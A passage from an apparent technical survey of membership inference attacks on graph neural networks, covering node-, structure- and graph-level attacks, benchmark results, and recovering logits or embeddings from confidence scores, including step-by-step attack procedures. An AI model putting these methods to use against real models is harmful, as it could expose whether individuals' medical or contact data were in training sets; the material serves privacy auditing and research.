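Without neighbours, $S$ is the node's own loss. Suppose this loss is 0.2 for the target model and 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 for three shadow models. The values of $e^{-S}$ for the shadow models are 0.368, 0.301 and 0.449. Their average is 0.373, and the logarithm of that average is −0.987. With a prior of 0.5, the last term is zero, so the total is −0.2 + 0.987 = 0.787 and the probability of membership is 0.69. With a prior of 0.1, the last term is −2.197 and the probability falls to 0.20.

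The attacker can get the same answer more quickly by comparing probabilities. The probability of the correct class is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, so the target model gives that class 0.819 and the shadow models give it 0.373 on average. The attacker multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two, which is 2.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so if the shadow models already average 0.95, the ratio can't exceed 1.05. With a prior of 0.5, the attacker's estimate for such a person can't rise above 0.51. This comparison prevents the mistake made by the invented classifier described earlier, which gave an easily classified non-member a 97% chance of being a member.

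Lassila and colleagues call this simple version BASE. It uses the same ratio as RMIA, and they proved that BASE and RMIA with $\gamma = 1$ always rank nodes in the same order. BASE needs far fewer queries, because the attacker can rank the target without querying the model about other nodes.

The example can be extended to include neighbours. Suppose the node is Chloe, the non-member in the earlier chain whose contacts Ben and Dev were both members, and that only Ben is counted. Connecting Chloe to Ben raises the target model's loss on Ben by 0.3, so $S$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If the same connection changes the three shadow models' losses on Ben by 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the estimate falls from 0.69 to 0.62. If the connection had instead lowered the target model's loss on Ben by 0.3, the estimate would have risen to 0.75.

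The rule is optimal only if its assumptions hold, and ordinary training does not draw weights from exactly this distribution. The proof also assumes that adding one node barely changes which models are plausible before labels are taken into account. This assumption is more reasonable for a large graph than for a training set of about a thousand papers.

### Guessing who else was a member

The attacker doesn't know the other nodes' memberships, so the exact rule averages over every possible combination of them, weighted by how likely each one is given the target model. Cora has 2,707 other papers, so there are $2^{2707}$ combinations, with no usable formula for their probabilities. Each combination also needs separate shadow models. With 1,000 target nodes, 8 combinations and 8 shadow models for each pair of node and combination, the attacker would have to train 64,000 models.

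G-BASE, the graph version of BASE, takes two shortcuts. It averages over a small sample of combinations, usually 8 with few shadow models and 16 or 32 with many, and it uses one set of shadow models for all targets and combinations. For each sampled combination, the attacker keeps only the edges among the supposed members and the target, sends the resulting query graph and calculates the probability.

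Lassila and colleagues tried three ways of sampling the memberships:

- Model-independent sampling flips a coin for each node, weighted by the prior. It makes no use of the target model.
- 0-hop sampling first runs BASE on each node's features alone, then uses the resulting probability to weight that node's coin.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling starts from a random guess and repeatedly flips some of the memberships. It tends to keep a change if the new guess fits the target model better. It discards the first 1,000 rounds and then keeps one guess in every 500.

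The third method required the most computation and usually did slightly worse than the other two. For GraphSAGE on Pubmed, the AUC was 0.63 with each of the first two methods and 0.62 with the third. The proposed explanation is that better guesses can't help much while the shadow models stay the same for every guess.

The choice of sampling method seems to matter on the two smallest graphs Lassila and colleagues tested, although they conclude that it typically matters little. On Cora, at a false positive rate of 1%, G-BASE found 15.6% of members with 0-hop sampling and only 8.4% with model-independent sampling. On Citeseer, it found 20.3% and 11.3%, respectively. The AUC, which averages over all false positive rates, barely changed on Cora and would have hidden this difference.

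### Results on six graphs

The experiments covered Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, Flickr, Amazon-Photo (a graph of products that people buy together) and Github (a social network of software developers). Each figure is an average over ten two-layer target models. The classifier attack in the table strengthens the 0-hop attack of He and colleagues by using features from eight shadow models instead of one. G-BASE uses 0-hop sampling. RMIA has no column because its results were almost identical to those of BASE, as expected from the proof.

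| Dataset and target model | AUC: classifier | AUC: LiRA | AUC: BASE | AUC: G-BASE | Members found at 1% false positives: classifier | LiRA | BASE | G-BASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 3.1% | 8.2% | 15.7% | 15.6% |
| Citeseer, GAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 5.2% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 20.3% |
| Pubmed, GraphSAGE | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
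| Flickr, GCN | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Amazon-Photo, GAT | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Github, GraphSAGE | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% |

On the four larger graphs, this classifier and the one that combined 0-hop and 2-hop queries dropped to random guessing or very close to it. The target models still leaked membership, since they were 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate on training nodes than on test nodes. If the queries used the same edges as the accuracy measurements, calling every correctly classified node a member would give an AUC of about 0.54 or 0.55 on each of these graphs.

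BASE scored only 0.55 to 0.57 on those graphs, so by AUC it adds little to the crude method of calling every correctly classified node a member. Its advantage is that it can identify the nodes most likely to be members, whereas the crude method treats all correctly classified nodes alike and would wrongly flag 47% of non-members on Flickr and 91% on Amazon-Photo. The classifiers may also have failed partly because they ignore the true label, which LiRA, BASE and G-BASE all use.

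BASE ignores the edges and G-BASE uses them, so comparing the two shows how the edges affect the attack's AUC. Using the edges raised the AUC on Pubmed from 0.57 to 0.63 and, with model-independent sampling, on Flickr from 0.56 to 0.60. On Cora it lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.77. Earlier attackers who added every known neighbour to a query often did worse than those who added none. An attacker who averages over many possible neighbourhoods can do better than one who ignores them, but not on every graph.

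### Where LiRA wins

With eight shadow models, LiRA fits each of its curves to only four values. With 128 it became much stronger, while BASE hardly improved. The table gives the share of members that each attack found on the two smallest graphs with 128 shadow models:

| Dataset and false positive rate | LiRA | BASE | G-BASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 1% | 35.5% | 19.8% | 19.2% |
| Cora, 0.1% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
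| Citeseer, 1% | 47.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Citeseer, 0.1% | 27.9% | 7.2% | 10.3% |

LiRA also had the highest AUC on Amazon-Photo, at 0.59. G-BASE had a higher AUC than LiRA on Pubmed, Flickr and Github. Lassila and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the bell-curve assumption fits each dataset and model. LiRA also uses more information than BASE. It compares the target model with separate distributions for members and non-members, including the spread of each, whereas BASE uses a single average.

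Lassila and colleagues regard these attacks as proofs of concept, because training so many shadow models is often infeasible on large real datasets. That objection is fair for a social network with millions of users, but the Incheon contact-tracing data covered 1,678 people, fewer than the papers in Cora. Training 128 small models on a graph of that size takes little compute, so anyone auditing a model trained on one should run LiRA too.

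The figures at a false positive rate of 0.1% are less certain than those at 1%. Cora has so few papers that the 0.1% rate allows at most two mistakes, so one more or one fewer can change the result considerably. For BASE with eight shadow models, the average true positive rate on Cora was 3.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points across the ten target models.

In the population of a million with 10,000 members, an attack with LiRA's results on Cora at a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 2,030 members and 990 outsiders, so about two in three of the people flagged would be members. On Pubmed, G-BASE with eight shadow models found 1.2% of members at the same false positive rate. That would mean flagging 116 members and 990 outsiders, so about nine in ten of the people flagged would be outsiders, even though the attack clearly beats guessing.

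The target models may also leak more than some real ones would. Lassila and colleagues only considered training settings that gave an average performance gap of at least 8 percentage points, because smaller gaps make attacks hard to compare. A model's owner could start assessing its risk without running an attack by calculating the ratio of test loss to training loss. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a strong relationship between this ratio and LiRA's success. The ratio reflects changes in confidence that an accuracy gap misses, though on a graph both losses would depend on which edges the owner includes.

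### Choosing a threshold without knowing the answers

An attacker can choose a threshold by treating some shadow models as practice targets. The attacker knows which nodes were in the practice targets' training data, so they can attack these models using the remaining shadow models and find the threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members. Lassila and colleagues did this with ten practice targets on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and used the average threshold on the real targets. The actual false positive rates ranged from 0.8% to 1.4%.

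Zarifzadeh and colleagues propose a shortcut for setting RMIA's threshold. With $\gamma = 1$, a threshold of 0.99 should give an expected false positive rate of 1%. That threshold was much too strict in the graph experiments. On Citeseer, it flagged no nodes, although RMIA could find 24% of members at an actual false positive rate of 1%.

The output of BASE is also unreliable as a probability of membership, even though the formula defines it as one. If members and non-members are equally common, the average results with eight shadow models imply that about 93% of Cora nodes scoring between 0.60 and 0.69 were members, but only about 66% of Flickr nodes scoring between 0.91 and 0.99 were. A likely reason is that models trained on Flickr are often wrong. If the shadow models give a node's correct class almost no probability, a target model that classifies it correctly produces a huge ratio,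 even for a non-member. The scores are useful for ranking nodes within one graph, but an attacker who treats a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance of membership could be badly wrong.

### When the shadow models don't match

In the main experiments, the attacker used the same architecture and training settings as the target. Lassila and colleagues also tested an attacker that used different ones. On Cora, the target was a GCN trained on 35% of the nodes, while the attacker trained eight GATs, each on 50% of the nodes, with a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

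| Attack on Cora | AUC, matched | AUC, mismatched | Members found at 1% false positives, matched | Members found, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 0-hop | 0.69 | 0.58 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| LiRA | 0.82 | 0.62 | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| BASE | 0.81 | 0.72 | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| G-BASE | 0.77 | 0.68 | 15.6% | 3.9% |

LiRA's performance fell most, and it found fewer members than the classifier. Offline BASE, with four shadow models that had not trained on the target node, lost the least and found 6.3% of members. Earlier experiments with classifier attacks had suggested that guessing the wrong architecture weakens an attack only a little. Here the attacker also had the wrong optimiser and the wrong amount of training data, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the three. A smaller training set alone could matter, because a model trained on less data will tend to have higher losses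 on nodes outside its training set, which makes the shadow models' losses a poor standard for judging the target model's.

### An attacker who holds the whole graph

Even the mismatched attacker had the whole underlying graph and lacked only the list of members. Each shadow model trained on a random half of that graph, so it shared many nodes and edges with the target's training data. Carlini and colleagues made the same assumption for images and found that LiRA worked just as well when the shadow and target models shared no training data. That may not carry over to graphs, because splitting a graph into separate parts removes the edges between them. Lassila and colleagues mention this loss of edges in explaining why they did not split theirs.

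The assumption is harmless for a hospital auditing its own model, since the hospital has all of this data. How demanding it is for an outsider depends on the attack. BASE requires the target's features and true label, but not the target's edges. In principle, an offline attacker could train the shadow models on another graph with the same kinds of features and classes. G-BASE also requires the surrounding edges and the features and labels of the people nearby.

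Some of the older attack classifiers could learn from Citeseer and then attack a model trained on Cora. Attacks that compare a node's loss with its expected loss can't do this, because the two datasets have different features and classes, so a shadow model trained on Citeseer can't supply an expected loss for a paper in Cora. To use such an attack on a hospital's model, an attacker therefore needs medical records in the same format as the hospital's.

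G-BASE also assumes that each person's membership in the training data is independent of everyone else's, both in its proof and in model-independent sampling, which draws each membership separately. This is reasonable when the challenger picks nodes at random. In contact tracing, however, someone whose contacts were all in the data is much more likely to have been in it too. An attacker who knew this could use a higher prior for that person and guess the memberships of connected people together, so G-BASE as tested may understate the risk in such a study.

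## Inferring whether a whole graph was in the training data

A drug company might train a graph classifier on thousands of molecules, each a separate graph of atoms and bonds, to predict which can pass from the blood into the brain. An attacker who sees the model's confidence scores may want to know whether a particular molecule was in the training data. Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*, point out that a competitor would care because a molecule's presence suggests that the company is actively researching it.

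In Khosla's node-level game, the attacker's input includes whatever neighbourhood they know. Molecules in a training set share no edges, so a molecule's scores depend only on its own atoms and bonds and on the model's weights. An attacker who knows the structural formula can rebuild the whole graph and submit the same input the model was trained on. The rule that Lassila and colleagues derived also loses its sum over neighbours and reduces to a comparison between the molecule's own loss and its expected loss.

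An attacker can easily get the complete graph of a known molecule, but other kinds of graphs can be hard to get. For example, if each graph is one patient's brain network, the attacker needs that patient's scan or something close to it.

### A trained classifier and five thresholds

*Adapting Membership Inference Attacks to GNN for Graph Classification* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presented the first membership attacks on graph classifiers. One uses the shadow-model pipeline described earlier, with whole graphs in place of nodes. In the other, the attacker converts the target model's scores for a graph into a single measure of confidence and compares it with a threshold, without using an attack classifier.

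Wu and colleagues tried five measures. In the table, $x$ is the vector of scores and $y$ is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the class the model predicts and a 0 for every other class. They use the predicted class because they assume the attacker does not know the true one. The last column gives each measure's value for scores of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Measure | Formula | Suggests membership if | Example |
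|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score | $\max_i x_i$ | high | 0.80 |
| Cross-entropy loss | $-\log\frac{e^{\max_i x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$ | low | 0.69 |
| Squared error | $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$ | low | 0.25 |
| Cityblock distance | $\sum_i \lvert x_i-y_i\rvert$ | low | 0.40 |
| Canberra distance | $\sum_i \frac{\lvert x_i-y_i\rvert}{\lvert x_i\rvert+\lvert y_i\rvert}$ | low | 2.11 |

The paper's squared-error formula omits the square, which would make the error zero for every graph. The cross-entropy formula applies softmax to $x$, so using it on confidence scores applies softmax twice. With logits, it would give the usual loss for the predicted class, which is 0.22 in this example.

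To choose a threshold, the attacker queries the target model with graphs from the same or a similar domain and looks at how the values are distributed. A stricter threshold improves precision but lowers recall. Wu and colleagues give no exact rule for choosing one, and found that a threshold chosen on one kind of data could fail badly on another. The trained classifier performed much better when the dataset changed.

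### What the 2021 results show

The experiments used four sets of protein graphs (PROTEIN_full, DD, ENZYMES and OGBG-PPA), one set of chemical compounds (NCI), and two sets of images converted into graphs (CIFAR10 and MNIST). These are the F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) that Wu and colleagues report for GCN, or for a deeper version of it on OGBG-PPA. The Canberra distance has no column because its results were within 0.001 of those for the cityblock distance.

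| Dataset | Classes | Performance gap | Trained classifier | Highest score | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Cityblock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEIN_full | 2 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| DD | 2 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| ENZYMES | 6 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
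| OGBG-PPA | 37 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| NCI | 2 | 0.38 | 0.65 | – | – | – | – |

Cross-entropy, cityblock distance and Canberra distance rank graphs in the same order. The cityblock distance is always twice the difference between 1 and the highest confidence score, and the Canberra distance depends only on that score and the number of classes. With two classes, all five measures produce the same ranking. Yet on DD, which has two classes, their F1 scores range from 0.19 to 0.77. Since the measures contain the same information, the thresholds must be responsible for that difference. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' conclusion that a threshold works well only on the measure that the model was trained to reduce, even though cross-entropy looks like the best measure by far.

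F1 scores can also make a useless attack look good. If half of the graphs are members, an attacker who calls every graph a member has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so the F1 score is 0.667. Against GIN, the cross-entropy attack had F1 scores between 0.665 and 0.674 on four of five datasets.

Wu and colleagues identify overfitting as the main cause of leakage from graph classifiers. For GCN, the trained classifier's F1 score correlated at 0.81 with the performance gap, and hardly at all with the graphs' density or number of nodes and edges. For the node-level attacks of Olatunji and colleagues and of He and colleagues, Wu and colleagues report correlations with the gap of −0.25 and 0.30, respectively. Training a graph classifier for longer also increased both the gap and the attack's success, which is better evidence because the data stayed the same.

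Still, the gap between training and test accuracy is a poor predictor of how well this attack will work on a given model. The trained classifier did equally well on MNIST and CIFAR10, although the gap was three times as large on CIFAR10. It reached only 0.60 against GIN on CIFAR10, and Wu and colleagues suggest that GIN is more robust because it generalises better. But that model classified 98% of its training graphs correctly and only 32% of the others, so an attacker who knew the true classes could get a membership advantage of about 0.67 by labelling every correctly classified graph as a member.

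### What has changed since 2021

Later researchers have used stronger attacks and stricter measures of success. Krüger and colleagues tested LiRA and RMIA on models that classify molecules, and counted how many training molecules an attacker could identify with no false positives. They also tuned each target model automatically and used standard methods to limit overfitting, so their models were more realistic than those of Wu and colleagues, many of which had classified every training graph correctly.

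The smallest dataset had 859 training molecules, labelled by whether they cross from the blood into the brain. For most ways of representing a molecule, the median attack identified between 9 and 26 of them, compared with 2 by guessing. Graph neural networks leaked the least, and the median true positive rate of attacks on them was on average 66% lower than for models using other representations. On the two largest datasets, with 48,837 and 137,853 training molecules, attacks on graph neural networks did no better than guessing.

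Wu and colleagues had concluded that graph neural networks can leak more than ordinary neural networks. On DD, the classifier they trained to infer membership had an F1 score of 0.89 against a GCN variant and 0.55 against an ordinary network. However, the ordinary network classified only 78% of its training graphs correctly, so it had probably memorised much less. The 2025 comparison is more relevant to a company deciding what to publish, but it doesn't prove that message passing protects molecules, because the other models also received their input in a different form, such as a list of 2,048 bits recording which fragments a molecule contains, and that may be easier to memorise.

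Attacks with a low average success rate can still expose the molecules that matter most. In the datasets with unequal classes, the attacks usually identified a disproportionate number of molecules from the rarer class, which in drug screening often contains the few compounds that work. Molecules unlike the rest of the training data were also easier to identify in most tests.

Dai and Lu (2025), in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can do without confidence scores altogether. Their attacker sees only the predicted class but knows the true one:

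1. Query the target model about the candidate graph. If the prediction is wrong, give the graph a score of 0.
2. Otherwise, make 1,000 copies and add or subtract small random amounts from the non-zero features of their nodes.
3. Query the model about every copy. The graph's score is the share of copies that the model still classifies correctly.
4. Call the graph a member if its score exceeds a threshold.

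The method assumes that predictions are more stable for graphs the target model trained on. The attacker uses a shadow model to choose the threshold and the size of the random changes. Against GraphSAGE on ENZYMES, the method was right for 82.5% of graphs, while flagging every correctly classified graph as training data would be right for 74%.

Dai and Lu compared this attack with two that use the scores. It had a higher AUC than the cross-entropy threshold of Wu and colleagues on 11 of 12 models, but it beat a threshold on modified entropy, which uses both the scores and the true class, on only 5. The highest AUC was 0.877, for modified entropy against GAT on ENZYMES. For GCN on PROTEIN_full, the cross-entropy threshold had an AUC of 0.516, although flagging correct predictions would give 0.656. The cross-entropy threshold probably did worse because its formula uses the predicted class,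 so a confident mistake looks like a sign of membership. In these tests, knowing the true class seems to have helped the attacker more than seeing the scores.

The highest figures from 2026 are for attacks on models that generate graphs. In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked diffusion models, which learn to produce new graphs by removing noise and return no confidence scores. In the stronger of two attacks, the attacker submits a candidate graph, collects 100 generated graphs and measures how similar they are to one another. The attacker expects them to be more similar if the candidate was in the training data. The AUC ranged from 0.750 on a set of molecules to 0.999 on social networks.

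Wang and colleagues report true positive rates at a false positive rate of 10%, which is too high to justify accusing anyone. If 1% of the graphs were members, an attacker with their best true positive rate at that setting, 98.5%, would still wrongly flag about ten graphs for every member found.

### Structures inside a training graph

An attacker may instead want to know how a few nodes were connected within one large training graph. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Subgraph Structure Membership Inference Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, studied whether a given set of nodes formed a clique, in which every node connects to every other, or a path through all of them. (An attack on a released graph embedding, described later, looks for much larger subgraphs.)

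If Ana, Ben and Chloe have all met one another, they form a clique of three. If Ben has met Ana and Chloe but the two women have not met each other, the three form a path. In a network of romantic relationships, such a path would reveal that Ben is involved with two people.

The training is transductive, so the attacker already knows that the nodes were in the graph and wants to learn about their edges. They can ask for a node's scores without supplying its neighbours, because the model has them. The attacker needs the nodes' scores and a shadow graph, which can come from a different source, whose edges they know.

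For each set of nodes, the attacker compares every pair of score vectors using three measures of similarity and sorts the results for each measure, so three nodes give nine numbers. A classifier trained on the shadow model's outputs then uses these numbers to predict whether the nodes form a clique, a path or neither. This can work because message passing tends to make the scores of connected nodes more alike.

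Wang and Wang tested the attack on GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, using Citeseer, LastFM and a Google+ social network. It correctly classified 52% to 75% of three-node sets and 46% to 60% of four-node sets. Guessing would be right a third of the time, because there were equal numbers of cliques, paths and other sets. For three-node sets, the AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89. Paths were harder to recognise than cliques. For GCN on LastFM, the attack identified 67% of the three-node cliques but only 37% of the paths.

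Predicting each edge separately and combining the results was right for only 25% to 37% of sets of three nodes. Wang and Wang attribute this to accumulated errors, but their way of combining the edges is also weak because it picks the single most likely arrangement. Suppose each of three possible edges has an independent probability of 0.6. The most likely arrangement is the clique, with a probability of 0.216, but the three possible paths have a combined probability of 0.432. An attacker who added the probabilities of arrangements with the same shape would correctly prefer a path.

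The balanced tests also don't reflect how rare these structures are. LastFM's 7,624 listeners form about 74 billion sets of three, of which at most about 720,000 are cliques or paths. Against GCN, the attack found 22% of such structures at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, an attacker who tested every set would flag up to about 158,000 real structures and about 740 million other sets. The false positive rate across the whole network might be lower, since most random sets have no edges and should be easier to reject than those in the test. Even so, the attack is much better suited to checking a suspicion about particular people than to searching a whole network.

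The three kinds of attack compare as follows:

| Level | Instance | Knowledge required | Signal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | One node, with any neighbours the attacker includes | The node's features, and shadow data or some known memberships | Confidence scores, or loss compared with expected loss | Not knowing which neighbours the model had in training |
| Structure | A few nodes from one training graph | The nodes' scores and a shadow graph | Similarity between the nodes' scores | Cliques and paths are rare, and paths are hard to recognise |
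| Whole graph | One separate graph, such as a molecule | The complete graph, shadow data and, for the stronger attacks, the true class | Confidence scores, loss compared with expected loss, or stability of the prediction | Telling a memorised graph from one that is easy to classify |

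## Recovering embeddings from confidence scores

Several attacks on a graph's edges start from embeddings, so an attacker who sees only confidence scores may try to recover the embeddings from them. Whether this works depends on how many layers the attacker tries to undo. Softmax is easy to undo if the scores are precise enough, but the layer before it usually discards too much information to be undone.

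### Undoing softmax

The logarithm of a confidence score is

$$\log p_j = z_j - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it disappears when the attacker subtracts the average over all $C$ classes:

$$\log p_j - \frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log p_k = z_j - \frac{1}{C}\sum_k z_k$$

Subtracting the mean from the logarithms of the scores gives the same values as subtracting the mean from the logits. In the earlier example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave scores of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The logarithms of these scores are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and subtracting their mean leaves (1, 0, −1). Subtracting the mean of 1 from the logits also leaves (1, 0, −1). The attacker still can't tell whether the logits were (2, 1, 0) or (7, 6, 5), because both give the same scores.

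Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, used this calculation to train copies of image classifiers, because a copy learned better from logits than from scores. On three classifiers, the recovered logits were wrong by about 0.00002 or less on average, while the plain logarithms were wrong by 3.9 to 5.0. On CIFAR-10, the copy was 88.1% accurate with the recovered logits and 73.2% with the plain logarithms.

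The errors were this small because the mean of the true logits was almost exactly zero in those models. Cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on this mean, so the loss doesn't push it to zero, and in a graph neural network the mean could be different for every node.

Some papers, including one by Lassila and colleagues, use "embedding" to mean the logits. In that sense, an attacker with exact confidence scores already has a node's embedding, except for an unknown constant added to every logit. The missing constant can matter when the attacker compares nodes. If one node has logits of (2, 1, 0) and another has (7, 6, 5), their embeddings are 8.7 units apart, but the recovered versions are identical.

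Undoing softmax adds no information, since applying softmax to the centred logits gives back the same scores. But like LiRA's conversion, it stretches out differences between scores near 0 or 1.

### When the scores are rescaled, rounded or incomplete

The calculation works only if the service applied an ordinary softmax to the logits and returned every score with enough digits. The table shows what happens otherwise.

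| Logits | What the service does | Scores returned | Centred logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | Rounds to three decimals | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.00, 0.00, −1.00 |
| 2, 1, 0 | Divides the logits by 2 before softmax | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.50, 0.00, −0.50 |
| 2, 1, 0 | Rounds to one decimal | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.07, −0.19, −0.88 |
| 2, 1, 0 | Adds noise of −0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.635, 0.255, 0.110 | 0.89, −0.02, −0.86 |
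| 20, 10, 0 | Rounds to four decimals | 1, 0, 0 | Undefined |

The divisor in the second row is called a temperature. Model owners often use one to calibrate a model, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its top score is 0.8. When a model uses a temperature, the attacker recovers a vector with the right direction but the wrong length. An attacker who knows that the temperature was 2 can correct this by doubling the result. The attacker can't work out the temperature from the scores alone, because logits of (1, 0.5, 0) with no temperature would produce the same scores.

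A single temperature shrinks every node's vector by the same factor, so the attacker can still tell which nodes are closest to each other. But some calibration methods for graphs use a different temperature for each node. *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (Hsu, Shen et al., 2022) introduces one such method, GATS, which sets a node's temperature using the node's own logits, its neighbours' outputs and how confident the model is about the node compared with its neighbours. An attacker can then compare the directions of two nodes' vectors but not their lengths. GATS also learns special scaling factors for training nodes and their direct neighbours, which might make members easier to recognise.

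Rounding causes the largest errors in the logarithms of small scores. With three decimals, a reported 0.665 lies between 0.6645 and 0.6655, so its logarithm is uncertain by only 0.0015. A reported 0.001 lies between 0.0005 and 0.0015, a range of 1.1 on the logarithmic scale. Subtracting the mean then spreads this error over all the classes, so the attacker does better using only the differences between the larger scores.

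In the last row, the exact scores are about 0.99995, 0.000045 and 0.000000002. With enough digits, the attacker would recover (10, 0, −10). With scores rounded to four decimals, they learn only that the highest logit exceeded each of the others by at least 9.9. The code in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) avoids taking the logarithm of zero by adding $10^{-9}$ to every probability. This would turn (1, 0, 0) into (13.8, −6.9, −6.9), while adding $10^{-5}$ would give (7.7, −3.8, −3.8). The result depends mostly on the number added, and neither choice recovers the difference between the second and third logits. Rounding probably destroys more detail for members than for non-members, since training pushes members' top scores towards 1.

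Some services return only the few highest scores. If an attacker sees the top three scores for Cora's seven classes, they can calculate two differences between logits. They also know that the other four classes share the remaining probability and that none of them scores higher than the third-ranked class.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes a way around this limit for language models. Some services let users add a number to the logits of chosen tokens (words or parts of words). An attacker can use this to push any five tokens into the top five and then solve for their original logits. If the number is too large, the calculation subtracts two nearly equal quantities and loses precision. The method can work against a graph classifier only if its owner offers a similar option.

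Random noise also affects the logarithms of small scores most. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shifts the logarithm of 0.665 by about 0.015 and the logarithm of 0.090 by about 0.11. If the service draws new noise for every query, the attacker can repeat a query 100 times and average the scores, which cuts the error to about a tenth. Averaging doesn't help if the service stores its first answer and repeats it.

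### One layer further back

If the embedding is instead a hidden vector inside the model, the attacker has to undo another layer. Suppose that the last layer is an ordinary one that handles each node separately. The logits are then

$$z = Wh + b$$

where $h$ is the node's hidden vector, $W$ is a matrix of weights with one row per class, and $b$ is a list of constants. To recover $h$, the attacker needs to know $W$ and $b$ and to have at least as many independent equations as there are numbers in $h$.

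A typical model for Cora might have 7 classes and a hidden vector of 32 numbers. The attacker doesn't know the mean of the 7 logits, so the scores give only 6 equations for 32 unknowns. The hidden vector can therefore change in at least 26 independent directions without affecting the scores.

As a smaller example, suppose the hidden vector is $(a, b, c)$ and the two logits are $a + b$ and $b + c$. The scores depend only on the difference between the logits, which is $a - c$. The hidden vectors (3, 1, 1) and (5, 9, 3) both give a difference of 2, so they produce the same scores. The scores therefore determine $a - c$, but not $b$ or the individual values of $a$ and $c$.

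The number of classes therefore limits how much of an embedding the scores can reveal. With 32 hidden dimensions, scores can reveal at most 2 directions for Pubmed and 17 for LastFM. Cora-full has 70 classes, so its scores could reveal all 32. If a molecule classifier has only two classes, the attacker gets a single number, however long the graph embedding is.

Six directions out of 32 may still reveal a good deal. They would contain about 19% of the squared length of a randomly oriented vector, but trained hidden vectors probably vary most in the directions that separate the classes, which the scores reveal.

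Language models, by contrast, have far more outputs than hidden dimensions. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, cite an estimate of about 4,600 hidden dimensions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 100,277 possible tokens. They prove that the logarithms of the scores, minus the logarithm of one chosen token's score, are a linear function of the hidden vector. An attacker who doesn't know $W$ can therefore recover all the information in the hidden vector, but only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix.

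*Sigsoftmax* (2018) proves that if the hidden vector has $d$ numbers, the logarithms of the scores span at most $d + 1$ dimensions, however many classes there are. This result would also apply to a Cora-full model with 32 hidden dimensions and an ordinary last layer, so having more than 33 classes would not reveal anything further about the hidden vector.

An attacker who knows $W$ usually knows the model's other weights too. If they also have the node's features and neighbours, they can calculate its hidden vector without the scores. Recovering the vector from the scores is useful mainly when the service looks up the features and neighbours itself and keeps them secret.

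A further complication is that many graph neural networks pass messages in their last layer as well. In a GCN, the logits for node $v$ are

$$z_v = \sum_{u} a_{vu} W h_u + b$$

where the sum covers $v$ and its neighbours, and $a_{vu}$ is the weight of each one. Even an attacker who could undo $W$ perfectly would recover only the weighted sum of these hidden vectors.

Suppose that Ana's only contact is Ben, their hidden vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the last layer averages the two. The attacker recovers (2, 1), but many other pairs have the same average, such as (3, 2) for Ana and (1, 0) for Ben. If Ana were also Ben's only contact, a GCN would give them identical vectors in every layer, and therefore identical scores, however different their symptoms were.

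Solving the equations for all the nodes together can sometimes separate the vectors, but this requires knowing every edge and weight, so an attacker who is trying to discover the edges can't do it. Sending Ana's features alone, as in a 0-hop query, would avoid the mixing. But the model would then calculate her hidden vector without her contacts, so the result would contain no information about who they are.

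Because GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' average, Cora's seven logits would depend on 64 hidden numbers instead of 32.

### Learning the inverse from a shadow model

Instead of solving equations, an attacker could train a decoder to guess the hidden vector:

1. Train a shadow model on a graph with the same kinds of features and classes as the target's.
2. Query it about many nodes, and record each node's confidence scores and hidden vector.
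3. Train a decoder to predict the hidden vector from the scores.
4. Give the decoder the target model's scores.

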